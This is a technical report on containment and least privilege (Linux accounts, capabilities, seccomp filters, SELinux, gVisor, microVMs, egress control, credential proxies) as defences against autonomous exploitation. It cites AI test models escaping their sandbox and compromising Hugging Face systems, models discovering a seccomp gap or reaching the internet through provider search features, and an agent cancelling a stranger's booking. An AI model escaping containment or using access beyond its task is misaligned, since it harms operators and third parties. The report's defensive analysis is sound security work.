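# Containment and least privilege as defences against autonomous exploitation

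## The attacks, the defences and the terms

Containment and least privilege are two ways of building a computer system so that a break-in does limited harm. Containment restricts, from outside a program, what that program can reach once it misbehaves or an attacker takes it over. Least privilege gives each program and user only the permissions needed for the task. Both ideas took their familiar form in the 1970s, when many people had begun to share one machine. They matter again because software can now carry out a break-in largely by itself. In autonomous exploitation, software finds and uses security flaws through a chain of steps it chooses, without a human directing each one. Defenders aim to keep the blast radius small, meaning everything an attacker can read, change or reach after taking over one component.

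### Processes, the kernel and accounts

A running program is a process. A web browser or a mail server runs as one process or several, and a process can start others. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs beneath them all and controls the memory, the disks and the network hardware.

The processor enforces this division. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version, using the kernel's older name, "supervisor". The processor checks every memory reference against two numbers, the lowest address the running program may use and how far beyond it the program may go. Only the supervisor may change those numbers, and a single bit in the processor is on when the supervisor is running and off when an ordinary program is. An ordinary program can switch that bit on only by using an instruction that also hands control to the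 supervisor, at an entry point fixed in advance. Modern processors divide memory more finely but use the same principle.

A system call is a process's request to the kernel, for example to open a file or a network connection. Without system calls a process can do little but calculate, so several of the defences below act on them. The kernel is also a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it controls the checks on those requests.

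Every process runs under a user account, and the kernel checks that account against a file's permissions before opening the file. Many accounts belong to programs rather than people, and a database commonly has its own. The administrator's account, called root on Unix and Linux systems, passes nearly all such checks. A credential is whatever proves the right to use an account or a service, such as a password, a cryptographic key or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents instead of a password). Anyone with a copy of a credential can usually use it as if they were the owner.

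### The stages of an attack

Serious break-ins usually take several steps. The attacker first needs a foothold, a place to run commands, and often gets it through a flaw in a program that accepts data from strangers. That program may have few permissions, so the next step tends to be privilege escalation, which means gaining more permissions than the compromised program had. The attacker can then read credentials stored on the machine and use them for lateral movement, which means going from one compromised machine or account to others. Eventually the attacker reaches the goal, which might be copying a database or shutting down a service.

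Real attacks skip stages, repeat them or take them in another order. But each step uses something an earlier step supplied, and defences can exploit this dependence. For example, a stolen password is no use against a server that the compromised machine cannot contact. Since 2026, AI agents (AI models that call software tools in a loop) have carried out whole chains of such steps. According to OpenAI, models it was testing escaped their isolated environment in July 2026 and compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

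### What automation changes

Automated attacks date back to at least 1988. On 2 November that year Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that broke into computers, copied itself onto them and spread from each copy to other machines. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) calls it a worm, meaning a program that runs independently and can propagate a fully working version of itself to other machines. It was the first such program to spread over a network automatically, according to *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

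The Morris worm broke into computers in four ways. It exploited flaws in two service programs, one that delivered mail and one that gave out public information about users. It also guessed passwords, and it followed lists of "trusted" machines, from which a computer accepted logins without a password. The worm never attacked the kernel, as GAO notes, and it could move between machines without doing so. A guessed password gave it all of that user's permissions, which often extended to other computers. The trusted lists existed because people disliked typing passwords, but they also gave the worm a path for lateral movement.

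Automation most obviously changes speed. In Spafford's chronology, the worm was on a Cornell machine at about five in the afternoon, at Stanford by nine, at Berkeley soon after ten, and at Princeton, Maryland, Dartmouth and Utah before midnight. It reached Purdue, Spafford's own university, at around four in the morning. A warning with a partial repair went out by email at 5:54, but Purdue's machines were so overloaded that Spafford could not read it until 8:18. The number of computers infected is uncertain. The usual figure of 6,000, a tenth of the internet at the time, reportedly began as an estimate that 10 percent of the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were infected, which somebody then applied to the whole network. GAO also cites a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet and estimated 1,000 to 3,000.

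Automation also makes retrying easy, so an attack can continue long after a person would have given up. The machines at the University of Pennsylvania had none of the flaws the worm could use, yet they logged 210 attempts over twelve hours. One computer in Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in one night.

Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That may be enough against somebody typing guesses at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can test them all in less than half a second. In 1988 most Unix machines kept their scrambled passwords in a file that every program could read, so the worm could test its guesses privately, without making requests that the system could refuse or record. Some sites told Spafford that it quickly broke more than half of their passwords. Spafford describes a remedy in which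 only administrators can read the file, every password check goes through a privileged call with a delay of half a second to a second, and repeated failures raise an alarm. With a half-second delay, trying all the four-letter passwords one at a time would take more than two and a half days.

Attempts can be made in parallel, however. Spafford observed that splitting the guesses among several processors shortens the work. The same holds for AI agents, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 of them, in separate sandboxes, in the July 2026 case. *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* is a commentary on that case from SANS Internet Storm Center, a group that tracks attacks on the internet. It finds the individual techniques mundane and advises defenders to watch for machine accounts that behave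 like a very fast and tireless human.

The worm is a poor guide to its successors in one respect, because its methods were fixed. It ran on only two families of computer, and staff at Purdue found that they could stop it by creating a directory with a particular name. An AI agent that meets an obstacle can look for a way round it. Even the worm had more than one way to spread, however, and Purdue found machines infected again after repairing their mail program.

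Saltzer and Schroeder discussed comparing the effort needed to defeat a mechanism, its "work factor", with the attacker's resources, but they doubted that the comparison could often be made for computers. Many mechanisms can be defeated only by searching for a mistake in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. Automation makes such searches easy, so a defence that works mainly by being tedious to get past should lose much of its value, while one that removes a path of attack, or imposes a delay that the attacker cannot shorten, should lose less.

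### Two old principles and one old problem

Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "no one knows how to build a system without flaws." Every penetration exercise they knew of had succeeded, across many different general-purpose systems. They also did not expect that a system could be proved secure, because preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, and proving it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat. They instead offered eight design principles meant to make flaws fewer and less serious.

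Least privilege is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles. They justified it mainly because it limits the damage from "an accident or error", and the same limits apply to an attacker who takes over a program. They also argued that it makes auditing easier, because if somebody misuses a permission that few programs hold, investigators have fewer programs to examine.

Another of the eight principles, fail-safe defaults, is that access should be denied unless a rule permits it. This makes mistakes in the rules easier to notice. If a list of permitted actions omits something a legitimate program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains. An omission from a list of forbidden actions has no visible effect, so it may go unnoticed for years until an attacker finds it.

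Least privilege depends on someone knowing what the task is, and for an ordinary application the developer knows. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, argue that this does not hold for AI agents, because the user gives the task in a sentence and may change it in the next one. Their example is an agent told to post a comment on one numbered issue in a software project. It should be able to open that issue and write in the comment box, but do nothing else in the user's session. Nobody could have written that policy before the user made the request. They say that how to derive such policies safely is still a research question.

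In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer can run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that the program passes the data to no one else. Blocking unauthorised access does not solve the confinement problem, since the program has to read the data to do its work. Lampson listed several ways the program could leak the data. It might write a file that the program's owner collects later, send a message to another process, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services. It might also vary its load on the machine so that another program can read the changes as a signal. Lampson called this last kind of leak a covert channel, meaning one that nobody intended for communication.

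Total isolation, with no calls to any other program, would stop a program from leaking data, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical because it also rules out calls to the supervisor. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor, which has to block every channel that its designers can list. Where that would take too many resources, Lampson suggested limiting how much can leak. Such a list can easily miss a channel. The SANS commentary reports that Check Point, a security company, found that the environment in which ChatGPT runs code blocked web traffic but still allowed lookups of internet names, which could carry data out. OpenAI closed the gap in February 2026, and there was no sign that anyone had abused it. Rules on which outside addresses and services a workload may contact are called egress control.

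### Five controls and three jobs

Five controls put containment and least privilege into practice. Sandboxing runs untrusted code in a restricted environment, often a container (a group of processes that shares the host's kernel but has its own view of files, processes and the network) or a microVM (a small virtual machine with its own kernel, used for one workload). Minimal process permissions means running each process under a non-root account that can open only what its task requires. Dropping Linux capabilities removes from a process administrator powers that Linux can grant separately, such as the power to reconfigure the network; these are unrelated to an AI model's capabilities. System call filtering blocks some of the requests a process can make to the kernel, on Linux usually through seccomp, while monitoring records the requests and searches them for signs of attack. Process-lineage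 auditing records which process started which, back to the first, and the record becomes a provenance graph when it also covers the files and network connections that each process touched.

Security work has three jobs: preventing the first foothold, limiting what an attacker can do from there, and detecting the attack. Repairing flaws and choosing better passwords belong to prevention. Of the five controls, sandboxes, reduced permissions and filters mainly limit the attacker, while monitoring and lineage records mainly detect the attack. The first three also shrink the attack surface (the code and interfaces that an attacker can reach from a given position), so they can stop a later step such as an attack on the kernel. The division shifts a little when a company deliberately runs an AI agent that can execute commands, because the agent has a foothold from the start and the sandbox is the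 first barrier it meets.

During the 1988 incident, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL), a US government research centre, improvised a form of limiting by cutting the links among its 825 unclassified computers and the internet in the early hours. LLNL's *The 1988 Morris worm, the internet's first cyberattack* reports that only six machines were infected and credits the quick response. LLNL was also lucky that one of its scientists was working late and saw the load on his computer jump. But GAO found that sites that disconnected had trouble getting word of the repairs.

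Detection depended even more on luck. The worm looked like legitimate traffic in transit, and people noticed it mainly because it kept reinfecting the same machines until they became very slow. Experts told GAO that a slightly improved version could have gone unnoticed for weeks. Saltzer and Schroeder similarly worried about relying on records of a compromise, because a clever intruder can undo them. An audit log is therefore of little use if the process it records can edit it.

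Christodorescu and colleagues draw the usual conclusion from decades of experience: hardening one component is seldom enough, so a system should enforce its rules at several layers, from the hardware and the kernel up to applications and the network. Engineers call this defence in depth.

### Kinds of evidence

Evidence of how well the controls work comes partly from design analysis and partly from studies of past vulnerabilities. Design analysis uses a system's rules to determine what a restricted process can still reach. It can show that a restriction closes a path if the restriction works as specified, but it cannot reveal mistakes in the restriction's own code. Studies of past vulnerabilities calculate the percentage of known flaws in a catalogue that a given control would have blocked, but the people who found those flaws often had no such control to get around.

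Controlled experiments, in which the same attacker attacks the same target with and without a control, come closest to showing cause, but they use targets built for the test. Deployed systems such as browsers show whether a control survives years of use and how much overhead it adds, although no one can replay those years without it. Incident reports describe real attackers and real systems. However, the organisation that suffered or caused the breach often wrote the report, and an attack that a control stopped at the first step seldom gets one. The eleven case studies of attacks on AI agents that Christodorescu and colleagues collected are also limited in this way. They identify the security principle that each successful attack violated, but they cannot show how often the same principle held elsewhere.

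## How isolation and reduced permissions limit an attack by design

Consider a worker, a background program that handles files customers upload to a website. It fetches a file from a storage service, extracts the text, stores the result and goes on to the next file. An attacker exploits a flaw in the parsing code by uploading a malformed file that makes the worker run instructions hidden inside it, which gives the attacker a foothold. The kernel cannot distinguish the attacker's requests from the worker's own, so what the attacker can do next depends on the worker's permissions.

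### What the attacker can do at first

Many companies would run such a worker under Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts and connects containers across a group of machines, known as a cluster. Its smallest unit is the Pod, which holds one or more containers. NSA and CISA's *Kubernetes Hardening Guide* (2022), from two US security agencies, describes the default settings. With those in place, the attacker can:

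- act as root inside the container, because many container services start that way even when the application has no need of it;
- create files, download programs and alter the worker's own code;
- read the access token of the Pod's service account, which is the identity the Pod uses to make requests to Kubernetes itself;
- contact any other Pod in the cluster, and outside addresses too, because Kubernetes applies no network policy until an administrator writes one;
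- make any system call the kernel would accept from that account, because seccomp is off;
- do everything the worker does in the ordinary way, which includes reading other customers' uploads.

An attacker with the token may not need to break out of the container. NSA and CISA say that intruders can use the token to compromise more of the cluster, though how much more depends on the role that administrators gave the account. The worker's access to customers' uploads is deliberate rather than a default left unchanged, because its job is to read them. Most of the restrictions below leave that access in place.

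### Accounts, Linux capabilities and the no-new-privileges flag

The oldest restriction is a separate user account. If the worker runs under a non-root account, the kernel prevents it from overwriting programs that root owns or opening other accounts' files, unless those files are open to everyone. An attacker who takes over the worker can still use its files and memory, the network, and every system call available to ordinary users. The worker needs its own account because services that share one can usually read each other's files.

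A developer can choose the account a container runs under when building it, or an administrator can set one when starting it. NSA and CISA encourage developers to choose a non-root account at build time, because an application built to run without root is more likely to work that way. Another option is user namespaces, which translate account numbers so that a process counts as root inside the container but as an ordinary user outside it. Kubernetes (2021) describes an early version of this approach for some of its own components. An attacker who took over one of these components while it was running as root could gain complete control of the machine.

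Neither method protects files that the worker's own account can write. An administrator can protect them by making the container's file system read-only, except for one directory for temporary files. The attacker then cannot alter the worker's program or save tools beside it, but can still run code that exists only in memory. NSA and CISA warn that some legitimate applications crash under this setting.

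Linux divides root's power into capabilities, some much broader than others. Leaving a process with CAP_SYS_ADMIN is close to leaving it with root, because that capability covers a long list of unrelated operations. The Debian Linux manual page lists mounting and unmounting file systems, setting disk quotas and changing the machine's name among them.

Each process has several sets of Linux capabilities. The kernel checks the effective set when the process attempts a privileged operation. The permitted set holds the capabilities the process may switch on, and the bounding set limits those it can gain from a program file when it starts a program. The launcher first removes entries from the bounding set, which requires the capability CAP_SETPCAP, according to Linux man-pages' *capabilities(7)*. It then clears the other sets and starts the worker. If it gave up CAP_SETPCAP first, it could not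 reduce the bounding set afterwards.

Dropping Linux capabilities and changing the account remove different powers. If the worker keeps the root account but loses every Linux capability, it can no longer mount a file system, reconfigure the network or switch to another account, but ordinary permission checks still give it the owner's access to root's files. If it instead runs under its own account but starts with CAP_SYS_ADMIN, it owns few files but can still make many changes to the system. The worker needs neither root nor any Linux capability, so the administrator should take away both.

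An attacker with an ordinary account can still become root by exploiting a flaw in a "setuid" program that root owns. Unix runs setuid programs with their owner's permissions, no matter who starts them. The usual example is the program for changing passwords, which needs root's permissions to write to a file that ordinary users cannot change.

The no-new-privileges flag blocks this path. Linux kernel documentation's *No New Privileges Flag* specifies that once a process sets the flag, starting a program can never give it a privilege it could not already use. The setuid mark and Linux capabilities attached to a program file no longer have any effect. Child processes inherit the flag, and no process can clear it. If every process under the worker's account has the flag, an attacker must compromise a process without it before exploiting a setuid program.

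The flag applies only when a process starts a program, so a process that already has the privilege to change accounts can still do so, and any process can still receive an open file from another process. The flag also does not stop an attacker from exploiting a kernel flaw, because doing so does not involve starting a privileged program.

### System call filters

So far the attacker has lost most routes to root but can still try nearly every system call. Kerrisk (2023), in *Using seccomp to limit the kernel attack surface*, counts about 400 on Linux and notes that most programs use only a small subset. Each is an entry point to kernel code that may have a flaw. A parser, for instance, has no reason to load a kernel module, so a filter can refuse that call before the code behind it runs.

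To install a filter, the launcher writes the rules as a short program in BPF, a simple instruction language created in 1992 to select network packets. It then sets the no-new-privileges flag and passes the program to the kernel, which returns an error if the process has neither the flag nor CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Without this requirement, an ordinary user could install a filter that makes selected system calls fail, then start a setuid program under it and cause that privileged program to misbehave.

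The kernel checks a seccomp filter before accepting it. The filter is a BPF program that can jump only forwards and has at most 4,096 instructions, so it always finishes. The kernel runs the filter at each system call and gives it a record containing the call's number, the processor architecture, the address of the calling instruction and up to six arguments. The filter returns an action, which can be to allow the call, allow and log it, return an error, or kill the process. If there are several filters, the kernel runs them all and takes the most restrictive action.

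No process can remove a filter once it is in place, and child processes inherit it. Without inheritance, an attacker inside the worker could escape the filter by starting a new process. Inheritance is also the reason for the earlier condition, because an inherited filter would be dangerous if the process started a program with more privileges than the user who wrote the filter.

The filter can read the arguments themselves but not the memory they point to. When a program opens a file, for example, it gives the kernel the memory address of the file's name, and the filter receives only that address. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this limit as a protection. If the filter read the name from the program's memory, another thread of the same program could change it after the check and before the kernel used it.

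As a result, a filter can distinguish kinds of access but not files. One of Kerrisk's example filters lets a program open files for reading, returns an error if the program tries to open one for writing, and kills it if it tries to create one. The filter can tell these requests apart because they are marked by flags, which are plain numbers. No seccomp filter of this kind can permit the upload and refuse the password list, so a worker that has to open files can open any file its account can read.

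Filters also keep no record of earlier system calls, so they cannot allow a call just once. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes the resulting weakness in containers. The software that starts a container installs the filter, drops privileges and then makes the exec system call to start the application. The filter must allow that call, so exec stays available for as long as the container runs, and the attacker inside the worker can use it to start any program in the container. Jia and colleagues built filters that do keep a count, but they had to modify the Linux kernel to do so.

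A developer can get much more protection from an ordinary filter by splitting the program into two processes. The first opens the upload and an output file, then passes both, already open, to the second, which does the parsing. Before reading any of the upload, the second process installs a further filter on itself that permits only reading, writing, exiting and a few memory-management calls. An attacker who takes over this parser cannot open a file, make a network connection or start a program. The first version of seccomp, in 2005, worked in much the same way, allowing only four system calls. The drawback is that the parser has to be restructured, and every library it uses has to work within the same few calls.

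Filters can also contain mistakes. One processor can support several conventions for making system calls, and the same number can mean different calls under each, so a filter that checks the number but not the convention can let the wrong call through. Linux kernel documentation describes this as the biggest pitfall, and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, reports that it still happens. CoSAI (2026) describes a test in which nine AI models faced a sandbox that combined a system call filter with two other restrictions. Some of them discovered unprompted that the sandbox's builders had left out the convention check. Newer models in the same test did not find the gap.

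The Linux kernel's developers write in their documentation that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox," and they recommend combining filters with other controls.

### Mandatory access control

Mandatory access control handles the file rules that a filter cannot express. Ordinary file permissions are discretionary, meaning a file's owner can change them. A mandatory policy applies even to the owner, and usually to root.

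SELinux, which the NSA originally developed, attaches a label to every process and file, and the kernel permits only the label combinations listed in the administrator's policy. The worker's label might allow reading the upload directory and the system libraries, and writing to the output directory. Landlock instead lets a process restrict itself without an administrator. The process lists the directories it will need and gives up access to the rest, and its child processes inherit the restriction. Recent versions can also limit which network ports a process contacts.

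Both check access later than a system call filter does, after the kernel has copied the file's name into its own memory and found the file, so the program can no longer swap the name. They stop an attacker who controls the worker from reading configuration files that happen to be open to every account. The attacker can still reach anything in the permitted directories. If uploads from fifty customers sit in one directory, the attacker can read them all, and no label on the directory will prevent this.

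The controls can also interfere with one another. Some SELinux policies tighten a process's restrictions when it starts a new program, but according to the Linux kernel documentation, this may not happen once the no-new-privileges flag is on. Adding the flag to a general-purpose launcher could therefore weaken the sandboxes of the programs it starts.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

If the worker runs in a container, the attacker cannot refer to files or processes outside the container's view of the system. Containers can also have limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes. These limits matter because, as NSA and CISA observe, some intruders want computing power, often to mine cryptocurrency.

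Some settings remove the isolation between a container and its host, so an attacker can get out without exploiting a software flaw. NSA and CISA advise administrators to reject privileged containers and those that share the host's process list, network or directories. CoSAI also advises against giving containers access to the control socket of Docker, a common container engine. Anyone who can write to that socket can tell the engine to start new containers with any settings, which amounts to having root on the host.

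Without such an opening, the attacker must find a flaw, and the host's kernel is the obvious place to look because the container uses it directly. Google's gVisor runs between the container and the kernel as an ordinary process that implements much of Linux's system call interface. It handles the worker's system calls and, where it has to, makes a smaller range of calls to the host's kernel. gVisor itself runs under a seccomp filter, so an attacker who took it over would still face a restricted interface. The security company Pillar Security concludes that the correctness of gVisor's own code becomes critical. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) demonstrate gVisor with three AI agents in separate sandboxes and the chat server they share in another.

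A microVM goes further by giving the worker its own complete kernel. The processor's virtualisation features keep that guest kernel within its assigned memory, and a small program on the host supplies a few simulated devices, such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, Amazon's version, also applies a seccomp filter to this program. Willison (2026), recommending Luis Cardoso's guide to sandboxes, likewise separates the designs by the kernel each uses.

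| | Kernel that the untrusted code calls | What must fail for it to get out |
|---|---|---|
| Container | The host's kernel, through whatever calls the filter allows | The host's kernel, or the software that runs containers. A privileged setting can open the way with no flaw at all. |
| gVisor | gVisor's substitute kernel, which is an ordinary process on the host | gVisor, and then the host's kernel through the smaller set of calls open to gVisor |
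| microVM | A guest kernel that serves only this workload | Usually the guest kernel, then the hypervisor (the host code that runs virtual machines) or the program that simulates devices, and any filter on that program |

An attacker who exploits a kernel flaw on an ordinary container host gains control of every container on the machine, whereas in a microVM the attacker gains control of a kernel that runs only one worker. Workloads in either design still share a processor with their neighbours, so a hardware flaw can leak data between them, much as in the covert channels Lampson described in 1973.

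Strong isolation matters little if the attacker has no reason to escape it. If a worker runs in a microVM but keeps its service account token and an open network, an attacker who compromises it can still send requests to Kubernetes and to every database that accepts connections from the cluster. The microVM limits only what the attacker can do to the host, so limiting the attack elsewhere requires rules on the network and on credentials.

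Keeping a sandbox short-lived also limits an attack. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) describes the usual practice of replacing containers rather than modifying them, and keeping the data elsewhere. If the company starts a fresh sandbox for each upload and destroys it afterwards, an attacker who sends a malicious file finds no other customer's file inside and loses the foothold when the job ends.

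### Egress control

NSA and CISA recommend a default policy that denies all traffic to and from every Pod, followed by specific exceptions. The worker needs only one exception, for the storage service it contacts. This stops the attacker from probing the company's databases, fetching tools from the internet or sending data to their own server. Kubernetes relies on a network plugin to enforce these policies, so they have no effect if the plugin doesn't support them.

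The cloud provider's metadata service deserves its own rule. It is an internal address from which a machine can obtain information about itself, often including credentials. CoSAI recommends blocking it. A parser doesn't need it, and an attacker who controls one container could use it to gain the permissions of the whole machine.

An attacker can still get data out through the permitted connection. They could write anything they learn into the result file and, because they are also a customer, download it. Lampson listed the same trick. CoSAI therefore wants defenders to treat every permitted channel as a possible leak, including an AI agent's connection to the company that runs its model. In the test with nine models, agents had access only to that connection, and some of them reached the wider internet through the model provider's own web search and page-retrieval features. An allow list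 of addresses cannot prevent this, because the provider's address is on the list. Somebody also has to restrict what the provider's service will do on request.

### Credentials outside the sandbox

An administrator can configure Kubernetes to leave the service account token out of the Pod, and NSA and CISA recommend this wherever the application does not use the token. The worker never makes requests to Kubernetes, so it can run without one. Where a program does need the token, the next best option is to give its service account a role with few permissions.

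The storage key is harder to protect because the worker uses it. CoSAI's solution is a proxy that injects credentials, a separate program that holds the key outside the sandbox. The worker sends its request without a key, and the proxy checks the request against a policy, adds the key and forwards it. An attacker who has compromised the worker can still send requests while they have access, but cannot copy the key and use it later from another machine.

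A proxy that approves every request to the storage service would still expose every customer's files, so its policy has to specify which files each job can access. For each job, the proxy could permit one read of the current upload and one write of its result. CoSAI illustrates the danger of a looser rule with an AI agent that cancelled a stranger's gym booking in 2026. The agent had legitimate access to the booking service, but that access wasn't limited to its own user's reservations, so a stronger sandbox would not have prevented the cancellation.

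Short-lived credentials also limit an attack. CoSAI proposes credentials for a single task, which the system revokes when the task ends. It argues that a fixed database password and a reusable key for the company's private network enlarged the blast radius at Hugging Face in July 2026.

With all these restrictions in place, an attacker who controls the parser can read the file they uploaded, write a false result, use up the processor time allotted to one job, and look for flaws in the guest kernel or the proxy. False results can still do harm. If another program trusts the extracted text and has a flaw of its own, the attacker can use the text to attack that program, and none of these restrictions prevents it. That program should handle the text as untrusted input.

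### The arithmetic of layers

People often defend this stacking of restrictions with multiplication. Suppose an attacker must pass three boundaries and each attempt at one succeeds with probability 0.05. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of passing all three with one attempt at each is

0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125,

or 1 in 8,000. Automated attackers do not stop after one attempt, though. The chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts at a single boundary is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.994. Cubing that gives roughly 0.98 for all three. On these assumptions the attacker needs 20 attempts per boundary on average, 60 in total, and software could make them in minutes.

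The calculation assumes that the attacker keeps each gain while working on the next boundary. If every failure sends the attacker back to the start, they need three successes in a row, which takes 8,000 runs on average. After 100 runs, the chance of having passed all three boundaries is about 0.012. This is a good argument for disposable sandboxes, and for filters that kill the process instead of returning an error. The argument weakens if the attacker can upload files as fast as the website accepts them.

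Independence between the boundaries is the more doubtful assumption. A single kernel enforces all six layers: the worker's account, its Linux capabilities, the no-new-privileges flag, the system call filter, SELinux and the container's isolation. Jia and colleagues state the premise in their account of seccomp: "The kernel is trusted." One kernel flaw that the attacker can reach through the permitted calls may defeat all six layers. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a flaw exists and the attacker finds it, the chance of a complete breach on the first attempt is at least 0.01, about 80 times what the multiplication gives. Adding a seventh layer in the same kernel would hardly change that chance.

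Layered boundaries protect better when they are built on different code, which favours putting a microVM around the container and a proxy on another machine. In *Sandboxing and AI*, akingscote (2026) takes a similar view, preferring gVisor nested inside a cluster with its own network controls and monitoring. Layers built on different code can still fail together if the same administrator configures them all from one faulty template, or if one stolen password opens them all.

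Attempts at one boundary are not independent either, which helps the defender. A boundary either has a flaw the attacker can find or it doesn't. If 0.05 is the defender's estimate of the chance that it does, repeating a failed attempt will fail again, and the attacker's overall chance of success stays at 0.05 however many times they try. Real attacks fall somewhere between independent attempts and identical ones, because attackers vary what they try, and AI agents vary it more than the Morris worm did. None of these probabilities was measured, and the calculations are useful mainly for showing which assumption most affects the result.

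Persistence can eventually reveal a password, but it doesn't help an attacker who needs a permission that was never granted. If a worker lacks the storage key, the proxy will refuse its requests for another customer's file however many times it asks, provided the proxy's code is sound. The attacker must instead exploit a flaw in the proxy or go through another program that has the permission. An attacker who takes over the kernel gains whatever the kernel was withholding, such as another account's files, but still cannot reach a credential that never entered the machine.

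### What official guidance recommends

The main guide to container security from NIST, the US standards institute, is SP 800-190 (Souppaya, Morello and Scarfone, 2017). A companion report from the same year, IR 8176, sets out the requirements for Linux. In their summary of the two, Chandramouli and colleagues place countermeasures at six levels, from the hardware and the host's operating system up to the container and the system that manages it. They recommend that each container have a list of permitted system calls suited to its application, and a list of prohibited ones that covers loading code into the kernel, rebooting the host and mounting file systems. They also recommend that containers be unable to mount the directories through which the kernel exposes its controls, and that people who only run applications have no access to the mandatory access control settings.

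The reasoning in the summary is based entirely on design. For example, a container that could mount the kernel's control directories might loosen its own limits, so it must not mount them. That inference is sound without an experiment, but an administrator with time for only two of the measures could not tell from the summary which two would stop the most attacks.

NSA and CISA make the same kind of argument. Besides the measures already described, they want administrators to enforce a minimum level of security automatically, so that Kubernetes rejects any container that tries to run as root. They call hypervisor isolation more secure than ordinary container isolation because hardware, rather than the operating system, enforces the boundary, but they don't give the number of escapes from either. The claim is plausible, since a virtual machine can reach much less of the host's code than a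 container can. Studies of past vulnerabilities can partly show how large the advantage is over a container with a tight filter.

CoSAI's 2026 paper is more empirical, though it doesn't measure the benefit of any control separately. It draws on that year's incidents and the test with nine models, and concludes that defenders should treat an AI agent like an insider who has real access and the skill to use it. Most of the measures it recommends would have been familiar in 2017. One directly addresses the weakness of design arguments. Before an agent runs, a program should attempt the forbidden actions, including calls made under the less common conventions, and confirm that the sandbox refuses them. NSA and CISA similarly call for periodic penetration tests. Such checks can catch a plugin that ignores its network policy or a filter with a missing rule, either of which would look correct on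 paper.

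## Studies of which past vulnerabilities the restrictions would have blocked

A system call filter closes off parts of the kernel, but analysing its design doesn't show how often those parts contain a flaw that an attacker could use. Several groups of researchers have estimated this from past vulnerabilities. They work out which system calls a program needs, forbid the rest, and count the known kernel flaws that an attacker inside the program could no longer reach. For example, two flaws in their catalogues are reached through keyctl, a call that manages cryptographic keys. If a program never uses keyctl, a filter can block the call, and both flaws count as blocked. Apart from occasional demonstrations, these studies don't carry out any attacks.

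### Working out which calls a program needs

Static analysis examines a program without running it. In one version, a tool searches the compiled program file, called the binary, for every instruction that makes a system call, then works backwards to see which call it makes. Most programs make their system calls through the standard C library, which contains nearly all of them, so allowing every call in the library would block almost nothing. The tool therefore traces which functions the program can reach and lists only the system calls those functions make.

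Tracing gets difficult when a program chooses a function at run time from a stored address. In *sysfilter*, DeMarinis, Williams-King and colleagues assume that the program might run any function whose address it could have stored. Their list in principle includes every system call the program needs, but it also includes some the program never makes.

A compiler, which translates source code into a binary, can do the same job with more information. In *Automating Seccomp Filter Generation for Linux Applications*, Canella, Werner and colleagues modified a compiler to rule out many candidates by comparing the types of data that functions accept and return. Their tool, Chestnut, also has a method that works on the binary when a program's source code is not available.

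The alternative is to run the program, record the system calls it makes and forbid all others. This gives a shorter list of allowed calls, but the list omits any the program didn't make during the run. *Confine*, by Ghavamnia, Palit and colleagues, gives three examples from the web server Nginx. Nginx uses one call only to delete old files when its cache is full, another only to display a directory listing, and two more only when an administrator upgrades it without dropping connections. A filter based on a short trial would probably break all three functions, and the failures might not appear for months.

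In *BEACON*, Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) ran containers under different settings and workloads, which revealed more of the system calls the containers make. In 15 container images (packaged containers) chosen for illustration, running the workloads revealed 22 percent more calls than running the same containers without them. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) proposes combining static and dynamic analysis so that an administrator can get a precise list of system calls without the developer's help.

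The lists for Nginx show how much the choice of method matters. Linux had roughly 325 to 350 system calls at the time.

| Method | Calls allowed for Nginx |
|---|---|
| Observed runs, in an earlier study that Ghavamnia and colleagues cite | 76 |
| Compiler, Canella and colleagues | 105 |
| Binary, Canella and colleagues | 106 |
| Binary, DeMarinis and colleagues | 128 |
| Whole container, Ghavamnia and colleagues | 160 |

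The last figure is the highest partly because it also covers the small programs that set up the container. Nginx made only 48 different calls when Canella and colleagues ran its tests under the compiler method.

Static analysis can also miss system calls that a program needs. Chestnut's binary method missed 13 calls that the database SQLite made in testing, which Canella and colleagues attributed to gaps in their prototype. They also ran sysfilter in its default mode on a version of the database Redis. The tool discarded the program's main function and listed only 12 calls, although the server made 35 in their tests. But that version of Redis did not meet sysfilter's stated requirements. DeMarinis and colleagues ran about 38,500 tests on 411 programs that met them, and none failed.

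### Counts for individual programs

Canella and colleagues tested 18 applications on a kernel with 349 system calls. On average, the compiler method blocked 302 calls (86.5 percent) and the binary method 288 (82.5 percent). The researchers also catalogued 175 kernel flaws, recorded since 2003, that an attacker can trigger through system calls. They counted a flaw as prevented only if the filter blocked every route they had listed, because an attacker can often trigger the same flaw in several ways and some calls have near-duplicates. By this measure, the compiler method prevented about 64 percent of the flaws and the binary method about 62 percent.

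Those averages combine ten tiny utilities from a package called BusyBox, such as the command that lists a directory, with eight larger applications. For the utilities, the filters prevented 84 percent of the flaws with the compiler method and 82 percent with the binary method. One utility, a command named true, does nothing except report success, and its compiler-made filter prevented 98 percent. For the larger applications, the filters prevented only 38 and 36 percent, and for the web server Nginx, 32 and 31 percent. The lower figures matter more to most defenders because strangers on the internet can send data to a web server but seldom to a directory-listing command.

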